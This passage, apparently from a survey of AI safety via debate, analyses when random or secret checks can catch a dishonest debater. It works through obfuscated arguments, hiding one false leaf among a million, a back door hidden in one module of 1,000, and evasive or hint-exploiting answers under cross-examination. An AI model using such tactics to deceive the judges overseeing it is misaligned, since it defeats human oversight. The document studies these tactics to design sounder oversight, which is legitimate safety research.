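The 2026 count suits a judge with more source material than anyone can read, such as a large program, while the 1995 count suits a short question with a very long argument attached.

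The first two rows of the table also show what unpredictability adds. Without coins, the debaters know which few bits will count, and the judge could work out the best play for those bits alone. If the judge tossed the coins publicly before the debate, the judge could do the same for each of the polynomially many outcomes, so debate would again decide only problems in P. Tossing the coins after the debate raises this to PSPACE, which is a larger class unless P = PSPACE.

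In both models, something has to direct the judge to one place in a long record, and naming a place takes about $\log n$ bits. In the model of Condon and colleagues, these bits come from coin flips, which the judge doesn't have to read. A fixed judge gets them from Bob and has to read them. Coin flips work only if the encoding spreads the error widely enough for a random look to hit it, whereas Bob can point to an error however small it is, but he has to find it first.

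A judge with a fixed number of coin tosses can't pick a random place in a long record but can still choose at random among a few ways of reading it. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, uses Demirci and Say's judge, who secretly follows one of several pointers. In earlier protocols, a liar whom the judge had missed could prolong a round forever, so repetition could not make the risk of failure arbitrarily small. Gezer lets the opponent concede a round after a lie, and the judge then starts again and draws a pointer again. Such a judge can settle every problem in P. With eight pointers, Gezer's formula gives 72 rounds and 216 coin tosses for an error below 1%, whatever the length of the question.

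### Random choices the 2026 theorems leave out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only coin flips that select what to read in a finished transcript. Their results don't apply to coin flips that pick the next sub-claim or question, because those change what the debaters say afterwards. They keep the debaters deterministic, reasoning that all-powerful players don't need randomness. They add that it is unclear how to define other kinds of randomised debate that would still be convincing and useful.

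Their fixed judge also depends on an opponent who always finds the error. This judge fails on an obfuscated argument because Bob can't locate the flaw. A random check still has some chance of hitting the flaw, so replacing a random judge with a fixed one can make judging worse when the debaters have limited abilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of such debaters as an open problem.

An encoding like that of Condon and colleagues would help if it could make a rare flaw common. It can for formal calculations, where the judge's rules are open to algebra, but a person's judgement is closer to a black box that answers one question at a time. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, proved that the constant-bit theorem fails for a typical black box, which they model as a random one. Suppose the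 question is whether the box would approve any document of a million bits, and the judge may read only 1,000 bits of debate. The honest debater may know such a document, but the judge can't read enough of the debate to learn what the document says. The debate can lead the judge to only roughly $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible documents, and more coins don't help. If the judge may read any polynomial number of bits, however, plain debate still reaches PSPACE with any black box.

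The same difficulty affects the count of $\log s + 3$. If one of the gates is a human judgement about a ten-page passage, checking that gate means reading ten pages. The 2026 paper also leaves open how such judgements change the total.

Random checks of human judgements work better when the conclusion does not depend on any single judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a calculation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. A liar has to falsify more than that fraction to change the result. If the fraction is 1%, a judge who checks 300 answers at random has less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. Their protocols need no second debater. In the general protocol, the AI system commits to all its questions and answers by sending checksums of them, and the judge picks the positions to inspect afterwards.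 They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This would remove independent errors, but not a mistake that most people share.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to debate. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can check one at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false one, even if he doesn't know which are false. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement may be enough to reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it is one in 50. The paper's protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to individual errors, and Alice then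 loses.

Bob's draw works like a late coin. The debate continues on the sub-claim he draws, and the chance that he has drawn a false one every time shrinks with each level. If the chance is 1/4 per level, it falls to one in 1,024 after five levels, so the debaters have to repeat the debate thousands of times. By comparison, the full tree would have about 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can find the flaw with fewer queries.

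## What secret spot-checks can catch in an obfuscated argument

Random checks rarely catch an argument with a single false sub-claim among thousands. A team at OpenAI encountered such arguments in 2019 and 2020, when it tested debate with people in place of the AI systems.

### Physics puzzles and human debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first half-year of this work. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water.) Two debaters who understood the physics defended different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, and a judge who did not know the subject had to pick the right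 answer.

At first the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, but the debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It wanted honesty's advantage to be clear without statistics.

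The dishonest debaters had learned to avoid committing to clear claims. They ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with questions of their own. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then said only true things within that framework. Others used ambiguous terms such as "the iceberg", which could include the air bubble in one sentence and exclude it in the next.

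The team responded with the structured format, in which each new round deals with one objection. They also used cross-examination, which helped against ambiguous words.

Neither change helped when an argument was too big for either debater to understand. Barnes noticed this while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. As the honest debater, she believed both must squirt equally far without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flawed step. Under the team's rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

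Barnes and Christiano later reported that, as far as they could tell, obfuscated arguments existed for every physics question they were studying. By then they had also improved the judging by accepting only judges who correctly answered all five questions in a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong. But the evidence that debaters can build obfuscated arguments at will is informal. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. It had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could probably get good at producing them.

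### Drawing lots for the next sub-claim

Someone has to decide which sub-claim the debate takes up next. Barnes explained on AXRP that a judge would only be guessing. If two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters usually know which one to pursue, but one of them wants to keep the mistake hidden. In the 2019 rules, the team left the method of choosing open and, to be cautious, let the dishonest debater choose.

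Later the team tried choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals, but the debates could keep returning to the same questions. Suppose the dishonest debater returns to the original question whenever its proposal is chosen, and the honest debater needs ten steps to reach something the judge can check. The honest debater's proposals then have to be chosen ten times in a row, which takes 2,046 random choices on average. With twenty steps, it takes about two million.

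Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to charge debaters for the right to choose, which they call recursion payments. If neither debater is willing to pay, the debate ends.

Suppose a win is worth 100 points and a debater loses one point for each choice it makes. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can expose it in twenty choices and finish 80 points ahead. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can make as many choices as it likes, but it will never find a mistake that earns the points back. The deductions also prevent a debater from steering toward an irrelevant question to force a draw. Barnes considered draws as serious a threat as wrong verdicts, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

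Recursion payments do not help against an obfuscated argument, and they discourage the honest debater from searching it for the flaw. Twenty choices still take 20 points from the debater, but if they have a one in a million chance of leading to the flaw, the expected prize is a ten-thousandth of a point. The honest debater does better by not searching, and the debate ends with the false argument intact. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

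### How to build an argument with one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for an obfuscated argument in formal logic. The dishonest debater must defend a false claim $F$. The notation $X \Rightarrow Y$ means "if $X$, then $Y$", which is false only when $X$ is true and $Y$ is false.

1. The debater picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either side knows, and claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Together these imply $F$. Because $F$ is false, exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which.
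2. To defend $A$, the debater picks another fifty-fifty statement $B$ and claims $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$.
3. To defend $A \Rightarrow F$, the debater picks $C$ and claims $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ and $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$.

There are now four claims, and the truth about $A$, $B$ and $C$ determines which one is false:

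| What is true | The false claim |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

Each row has probability 1/4. The debater defends $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ instead of plain $B$ because $B$ might be false even if $A$ is true, which would add a second flaw to the argument. If $A$ is true, $B \Rightarrow A$ is true whether or not $B$ is, so a true claim always splits into two true claims. A false claim always splits into one true claim and one false one, so exactly one claim at the bottom is false however often the debater repeats the step.

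The judge directly checks the statements at the bottom, which are called leaves. After $d$ levels there are $2^d$ leaves, or 1,048,576 after twenty levels, and each is the false one with probability $2^{-d}$.

In this construction, $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ is equivalent to "$A$ or $B$". Suppose the debater uses the same twenty statements in every branch, one for each level. Each leaf then rules out one combination of truth values for those statements, and together the leaves rule out all 1,048,576 combinations. One combination must hold, so one leaf is false, and finding it requires knowing whether each of the twenty statements is true.

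People don't use these formal terms when debating a topic like icebergs, so Barnes and Christiano also describe an informal version. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected useful falsehoods that the opponent can't identify.

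The judge can't reject every long argument whose steps might hide a mistake, because honest arguments can look the same. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has published. The honest debater shows that it is not prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

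Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, since the honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. In physics, however, they found no such obvious difference. The honest arguments were long too. Two that they drew up had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and a mistake in any of many claims could have undermined the whole argument.

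### What ten random checks are worth

Suppose the judge checks ten of the 1,048,576 leaves at random and never makes a mistake. The chance of finding the false leaf is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx \frac{1}{105{,}000}.$$

Keeping the choice of leaves secret makes almost no difference. If the dishonest debater sees the ten positions after writing the argument, it still can't tell whether one of them is the false leaf. If it sees them before writing, it can fill those positions with statements it knows are true, which keeps the flaw out of them. This lowers the chance of detection from one in 105,000 to zero, which would hardly change anyone's behaviour.

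A large penalty can deter lying even when detection is rare. If an undetected lie earns one point, the penalty must exceed about 105,000 points, because the debater gets away with about 105,000 lies for every one that is caught.

Barnes and Christiano's scoring rule acts like such a penalty. Each debater states how likely a claim is to be true, and its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, accurate probabilities score best. Here the honest debater would say that each leaf has one chance in 1,048,576 of being false. To make $F$ look 95% certain, the dishonest debater has to claim that the chance is twenty times smaller. This exaggeration lowers its score by an average of about two millionths of a point for each leaf checked. The rule does favor honesty, but the effect is far too small to notice among the ordinary variations of a debate.

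The judge's own mistakes make matters worse. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound leaves, an honest debater fails at least one of ten checks with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

A dishonest debater fails about 9.6% of the time too, since nearly all of its leaves are sound. The false leaf raises its failure rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. It would take about nine billion debates of each type to distinguish this difference from chance. A penalty of 105,000 points would lower the honest debater's score by about 10,000 points per debate on average.

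The judge could ask other people to recheck every leaf it rejects. If three people each wrongly reject 1% of sound leaves, their mistakes are independent, and rejection requires all three to agree, a sound leaf is rejected one time in a million. False alarms over ten checks would then be about as common as genuine discoveries. But people who find the same physics confusing are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and 1% may already be optimistic. In the physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable.

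Random checks become useful if the lie needs many false leaves:

| Share of the leaves that are false | Chance that ten checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf in 1,048,576 | 0.001% | 996,148 |
| 0.1% | 1% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |

The number of checks depends on the share of false leaves and hardly at all on the size of the argument.

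To catch a lie that needs 1% of the leaves to be false, a fallible judge would need more checks and a different rule. With an error rate of 1%, 299 checks lead to about three wrong rejections of an honest debater's leaves, so the judge can't treat a single rejection as proof of lying. It has to count them. If it makes about 1,700 checks and treats 25 or more rejections as proof, it will wrongly convict an honest debater less than one time in twenty, and miss a dishonest one about equally rarely. (This assumes that the judge always recognises a false leaf.)

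Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem that shows how a random search can miss even a lie with many errors. Two debaters can count exactly over short intervals but can only estimate over long ones. The dishonest debater adds 1,000 to the total for a long interval and spreads the excess evenly over its two halves. Neither half looks wrong, because the excess is smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates. The honest debater therefore has to pick a half at random, which leaves about half the errors out of the debate. After ten such choices, about one error remains, and if the intervals are still too long to count exactly, the honest debater will probably miss it in the next choices.

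### Who knows where the flaw is

Secrecy makes so little difference in these calculations because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. The following table gives the chance of finding the flaw in the other cases, assuming $N$ leaves, one of them false, and a judge who never errs. The opponent can name one leaf, or the judge can check $m$ leaves. A check is foreseeable if the proposer, the debater who makes the argument, knows before writing it which leaves will be checked.

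| | Opponent knows the place | Opponent does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer knows the place** | Opponent's choice: certain; foreseeable check: zero; unforeseeable check: $m/N$ | Opponent's choice: $1/N$ at best; foreseeable check: zero; unforeseeable check: $m/N$ |
| **Proposer does not know** | Opponent's choice: certain; foreseeable check: $m/N$; unforeseeable check: $m/N$ | Opponent's choice: $1/N$; foreseeable check: $m/N$; unforeseeable check: $m/N$ |

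(The bottom row assumes that the proposer leaves the place of the flaw to chance even when it knows which leaves the judge will check.)

Unpredictability raises the chance of detection only when the proposer knows where the flaw is. If the opponent also knows, the judge doesn't need a random check, because the opponent can point to the flaw. Random checks therefore matter most when the proposer knows where the flaw is and the opponent can't find it.

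For example, an AI system might write a program of 1,000 modules and hide a back door in one of them, while a weaker system judges the code. If the judge checks ten modules at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the back door, so a penalty of about 100 times the gain would deter the attempt. The judge can choose the modules after the author submits the program, so randomness generated at that point is enough. The choice must be random because an author who has learned the judge's habits can predict an instinctive choice.

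Debate researchers usually assume that if one debater knows where the flaw is, the other does too. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a new protocol, and a reader asked what happens when this assumption fails. Irving answered that the two debaters are meant to be the same model, or similar ones. If the opponent can also read the proposer's thoughts or context, he expects that the proposer can't hide anything from it. He added that this fails if the proposer is a very different or a stronger model. The more of the proposer's knowledge the opponent shares, the less a judge gains from unpredictable checks.

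The table also leaves out partial knowledge, which can make the opponent far more successful than choosing at random. If the opponent correctly guesses which half of each sub-claim contains the flaw 60% of the time, it reaches the false leaf after twenty levels about once in 27,000 debates, which is more often than ten random checks would find it. At 80% it succeeds once in 87 debates, and at 90% once in eight. Replacing the opponent's choice with a fair draw would remove this advantage.

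Barnes wrote in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the important factor is how quickly evidence builds up about which debater is dishonest as the debate moves down the tree. An argument can be longer if each step reveals more. This suggests that a judge should use random checks where the opponent's hunches are no better than chance, and otherwise let the opponent choose what to check.

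### When to trust an argument nobody can fault

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw it had. A random search can do this if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If an argument is larger and more fragile, the judge learns little when nobody finds a flaw, because nobody would have found one anyway.

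In complexity terms, they say, debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a helper can write a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random coins. MA contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class that debate reaches in theory without any coins. It is far below NEXP, the class that debate with cross-examination was expected to reach. They saw a similar limit with human experts, who can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

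Debate could still help with arguments too large for a person to check, since a trained model of human judgement can do most of the checking. Barnes and Christiano expect that such arguments will have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Suppose a training run contains ten million debates with ten checks each, and a dishonest debater uses the million-leaf argument in all of them. With a 1% error rate, the checks will find the false leaf about 95 times and reject sound leaves in about 956,000 debates, and the training process has no way to separate the correct rejections from the mistaken ones. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to check every leaf, the debaters can write out their whole arguments for the model to read.

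The conclusion depends on how often obfuscated arguments occur, and Barnes has become less sure how often they do. In 2025, in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she called it "definitely plausible" that her recipe does not work for arbitrary claims. The recipe needs a constant supply of relevant statements about which both debaters are equally ignorant, and debaters who understand a subject may not have enough of them. She also thought that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and should have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

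Independent evidence can make an argument robust, as in Li and colleagues' example of a claim that 66 papers are said to support, whereas a proof that depends on every step fails if one step is wrong. The judge also needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent, which Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open problem. Nobody has measured how many important questions have robust arguments. Irving said in the same discussion that later experiments had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such arguments are rare.

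Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind overview of safety research, describes an opponent who "can do no better than random guessing" and calls possible remedies an area of active research. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the opponent gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

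*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, borrows rules from American competitive debating but doesn't propose that the judge check anything at random. The post responds to experiments in which a critic model saved its best objection for its last turn, when nobody could answer it. It recommends separating the speeches that introduce arguments from later rebuttals, in which new arguments are forbidden, and giving the last word to the side that has to prove its case.

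Randomness comes up only in the comments on the post, where a former competitive debater suggests bringing back recursion payments, which would let a debater pay for another round to answer a late objection. If both sides wanted to pay, a random draw would decide. This would discourage debaters from holding objections back, but it would not help with a flaw that neither side can find. The ban on new arguments would be more useful for random checks, though the post does not mention this. The ban forces debaters to commit to their arguments halfway through, so the judge could then draw one at random for closer inspection.

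A secret check can test whether the dishonest debater has the abilities its claims require, as well as locate the flaw. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater claims to know that none of the ranges contains a factor, which it could know only if it could factor large numbers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, proposes testing this ability. The opponent secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The opponent knows the answer because it chose the primes. The copy has not seen the debate and should not be able to tell the planted question from a real one.

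If the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a copy that can't factor numbers will be wrong half the time. It will answer ten such questions correctly about once in a thousand attempts, whereas ten random checks of the original argument will miss the flaw 99.999% of the time. This test needs a hidden coin, as the test with two scrambled graphs does, but the random checks don't.

For some problems, the opponent can't plant a question. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of puzzles built on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. In one of their puzzles, finding a single question together with its answer is hard, so the opponent has nothing to ask. In a slightly different puzzle, the opponent can choose the answer first and work out the question from it.

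A reader raised the more basic objection that the copy could simply answer "I don't know." According to the reply, this answer counts against the debater only if the planted question is about as hard as the questions in the debate, and nobody knew how to define that similarity usefully. A debater that claims to know the answers in the debate but not the answer to an equally hard planted question has contradicted itself, but an honest debater might also say "I don't know" to a harder one.

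## Questioning copies that cannot compare answers

Barnes and colleagues had already used saved copies for cross-examination in their 2019 rules. The aim was to stop dishonest debaters from changing what their words meant halfway through a debate, which is a simpler use of the copies than planting questions.

### One question, two bad answers

Under the 2019 rules, cross-examination works like this:

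1. A debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The organisers restore a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing what happened later in the debate.
4. The debater can show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument.

The debater may ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge doesn't see the other answers, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

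Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. As part of that count, she claims there are five primes up to 10, which is also one too many. She divides these into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob attacks the second number, Alice can say she meant to include 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he attacks the addition instead, she can say she meant to exclude 5, so she hasn't counted anything twice.

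A copy of Alice saved before Bob's choice doesn't know which meaning she will need. In the example, the copy says the range starts above 5. That leaves only 7, so Bob attacks the second number and wins. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the addition. If Alice later contradicts her copy, Bob can show the judge both answers.

In a case this simple, Bob could have asked Alice what she meant before choosing where to attack. Asking becomes impractical when defining a concept takes more words than the debate allows. In the iceberg debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water displaced by the iceberg's whole weight. Even "weight" had two meanings, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up slightly. With cross-examination, Bob can settle many such points without the judge seeing them, then show the judge only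 the one that decides the debate.

The copy could also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues replied that a debater whose copy won't say whether a claim is true can't rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the evasive answer. They still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

### Hiding the path and hiding the question

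The judge in this example does not toss a coin. Bob chooses the question, and Alice would gain nothing by predicting it, because both answers lose. The only requirement is that the copy not know which sub-claim Bob went on to attack.

A judge who draws the question at random needs a different kind of secrecy. Suppose Alice claims that she can make a long formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", each with three variables that can be true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it has to make every clause true. The judge questions two saved copies of Alice, which can't communicate:

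1. The judge draws a clause at random and asks the first copy for the values of its three variables.
2. The judge draws one of those three variables at random and asks the second copy for its value, without revealing the clause.
3. Alice fails if the first copy's values break the clause, or if the two copies disagree about the variable they were both asked about.

If Alice has an assignment that makes the whole formula true, her copies can answer from it and always pass. If no such assignment exists, the second copy gets her into trouble. It sees only the name of a variable, so its answers to all possible questions form one fixed assignment. (If it answers at random, the argument applies to each assignment it might use.) Suppose every assignment breaks at least a share $e$ of the clauses. The judge then draws a clause broken by the second copy's assignment with probability at least $e$. To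 avoid failing immediately, the first copy has to change at least one of the three values, and the judge asks the second copy about a changed one with probability at least 1/3. The chance of catching Alice in each round is therefore at least

$$\frac{e}{3}.$$

With $e = 0.1$, this is one in 30. After 89 independent rounds, each with freshly restored copies, her chance of having escaped every time is at most $(29/30)^{89}$, or about 4.9%. The judge therefore catches her with probability at least 95%.

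If the second copy knows the clause, this check never catches the liar. Any single clause is easy to make true, so both copies can follow a rule such as "choose the first variable's value so that the clause is true, and make the others false". Because they come from the same model, they can do this without communicating.

The smallest example has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating some, all or none of the variables. Every assignment breaks exactly one clause. If the second copy calls every variable true, the broken clause is "not $x$ or not $y$ or not $z$". When the judge draws this clause, the first copy has to call at least one variable false, say $x$. The judge then has a one in three chance of asking the second copy about $x$, which it calls true. Over all eight clauses, the judge catches Alice once in 24 rounds on average. If the second copy knew the clause,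 it would also call $x$ false, and the judge would never catch Alice.

The judge must therefore hide its random draw from the second copy, but not from the first, which can't answer without seeing the clause. Making the draw later doesn't remove the need for secrecy, because neither copy has written down its values in advance.

### When only one clause is broken

Everything depends on $e$. If the best assignment breaks only one of $M$ clauses, $e$ is $1/M$ and the guaranteed rate falls to

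$$\frac{1}{3M}.$$

With 1,048,576 clauses, as many as the obfuscated argument had leaves, the chance of catching Alice in one round is about one in 3.1 million. The judge would need about 9.4 million rounds for a 95% chance of catching her. Separating the copies prevents Alice from changing her story, but it doesn't help the judge find a single flaw in a consistent story, so the obfuscation problem returns.

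Encodings like those of Condon and colleagues would raise $e$, but only for formal calculations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists using techniques from proofs with several separated provers as an open problem for prover-estimator debate.

An opponent who knows where the flaw is can make up for a small $e$. If Bob knows how the second copy would answer, he can tell the judge which clause to ask about. The first copy then has to change one of its values, and the judge catches Alice at least one time in three, however many clauses there are. Eight rounds on that clause give the judge at least a 95% chance of catching her.

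### The claimed rise from PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues use an informed opponent of this kind to argue that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. They consider a machine that runs for exponentially many steps and has a state too large for the judge to read. Alice claims the machine ends in a certain state, and Bob denies it.

In plain debate, Alice can describe the states only vaguely. After two moves, Bob faces a stretch of the calculation whose beginning, middle and end are all vague. Each half may make sense under some reading of these states, even if no single reading fits both. A polynomial number of questions isn't enough for Bob to work out which half to attack.

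With cross-examination, the argument goes as follows:

1. Save a copy of Alice at the start. For every bit of every state, there is an answer that the copy gives at least half the time. Together these answers form a table of the whole run.
2. If Alice's claim is false, the table contains an error somewhere. Bob knows how the copy would answer, so he knows where the error is.
3. Bob steers the debate toward the error by choosing one half of the run at each turn. For a run of $2^{100}$ steps, this takes a hundred choices.
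4. At the faulty step, only a few bits matter, and Alice has to state them. If she follows the table, the judge sees that the step breaks the machine's rules.
5. If she changes a bit to hide the error, Bob asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit. Each contradicts her with probability at least 1/2, so ten attempts produce a contradiction with probability at least 99.9%.

The table can also contain a proof of exponential length, since each part of the proof has to be consistent with only a few other parts. This is how debate can decide problems in NEXP. If the proof is valid, an honest Alice answers from it and Bob finds nothing to attack.

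The argument needs several assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.
- Bob knows everything Alice knows, including how often her copy would give each answer.
- The copy's answers don't depend on anything that happened after its creation.
- The judge runs in polynomial time and applies the rules without mistakes.

The judge doesn't need randomness in this argument, because Bob's knowledge replaces the random questions used in the clause game. The NEXP result therefore supports hiding the path of the debate from a copy, but it is not evidence that random questions from the judge expand the set of problems debate can decide.

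Alice could undermine that knowledge if her copies shared a random number that Bob couldn't see. The copies could use it to choose where to put an error, so their answers would still agree but Bob would no longer know which step to attack. Barnes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Bob knows everything Alice knows. Their full proof is in a separate note on teams without secrets. One reader found it hard to parse and asked for a version in standard terms.

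Barnes and colleagues also worried that the game might have no stable best strategies. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. A team loses if its members make different moves, and neither team can coordinate in secret. If a player can predict its partner, its opponents can too, so the team can't be both coordinated and unpredictable. They feared that this could make the training of AI debaters unstable.

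In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) accepts the NEXP result but warns that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the difference between reaching NP and NEXP might be very small in practice. Barnes and Christiano's limit of MA for polynomial-time debaters supports the same conclusion.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares several supervision methods in these terms, and the post led to an argument about whether such results matter. One commenter reasoned that physical machines can't solve problems outside P and so can't play these games perfectly, which would mean that arguments about perfect play don't establish that the trained system is safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as a proof that a learning algorithm works with unlimited data is a reason to trust it more. That seems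 a fair reason to prefer one design over another, but it gives no estimate of how often a real debate with cross-examination would reach the wrong verdict.

### Standing in for a copy

Restoring an earlier version of an AI system is simple, but the experiments had human debaters. Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes.

The first was backtracking. If Alice gives an answer that Bob didn't expect, the debate returns to the round he was asking about. Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there. Bob can now make different choices, so Alice gains nothing by changing her meaning later. Backtracking relies on Alice committing to her answer rather than on a copy not knowing her other answers, but it needs good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

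The other substitute was a team of two, in which Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. If Bob suspects that Alice has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, he can challenge it. Alice's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, along with any notes Alice has left, and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it.

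Readers soon found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should always issue a challenge. The challenge also passes information to the challenger's partner, who reads the whole debate. And if the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from issuing one.

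One reader suggested asking Alice and her partner the same yes-or-no question and declaring Bob the winner if their answers differed. Another pointed out that they could agree to say yes to everything. To prevent this, the organisers could randomly reverse the question for one of them, asking one whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. This hidden randomness fails if the partners can tell which question is reversed. An honest team could still lose over a question so obscure that two sensible people would answer it differently.

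In the version that Barnes and Christiano described a year later, the partner sees the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the cross-examination questions. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean. This version avoids the guessing game, but an honest partner can still misunderstand the notes.

Copies of an AI system can make honest mistakes too, and letting the opponent pick from ten answers makes the judge more likely to see one. If a liar's copy gives a damaging answer 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers will be damaging. But if an honest debater's copy misreads the question 5% of the time, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of ten will be wrong. A judge who sees only the chosen answer can't tell whether it exposes a lie or is an honest mistake. Showing all ten answers would help, but the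 judge would have more to read.

### What a question gives away

A copy that hasn't seen the debate may still guess how it went. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' post noted that Alice's partner could win by predicting what Alice and Bob would do later and choosing an answer to match. The wording of the question can make this easier. "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" reveals little about the debate, but "Does the iceberg that sinks lower include the air?" suggests that Bob is attacking the claim about sinking, so the copy can choose the meaning that makes the claim true.

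In the clause game, the variable's name is a harmless hint. Even if it lets the second copy guess the clause, the copy would give the same answer every time it heard that name, so its answers would still form one fixed assignment. The harmful hints are those that differ between two questions about the same variable, such as the wording or the time the judge takes to ask. The judge should therefore ask about a variable in exactly the same way whichever clause it came from.

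If the second copy learns the clause in a share $p$ of rounds, independently of which clause it is, the guaranteed detection rate becomes $(1-p)e/3$. With $e = 0.1$, a leak in half the rounds raises the number of rounds needed for a 95% chance of detection from 89 to 179. A leak that depends on the clause can be much worse. If Alice's assignment breaks a tenth of the clauses and the second copy can recognise just those, it can change its answers there and never get caught, even though the judge would measure a leak in only 10% of rounds.

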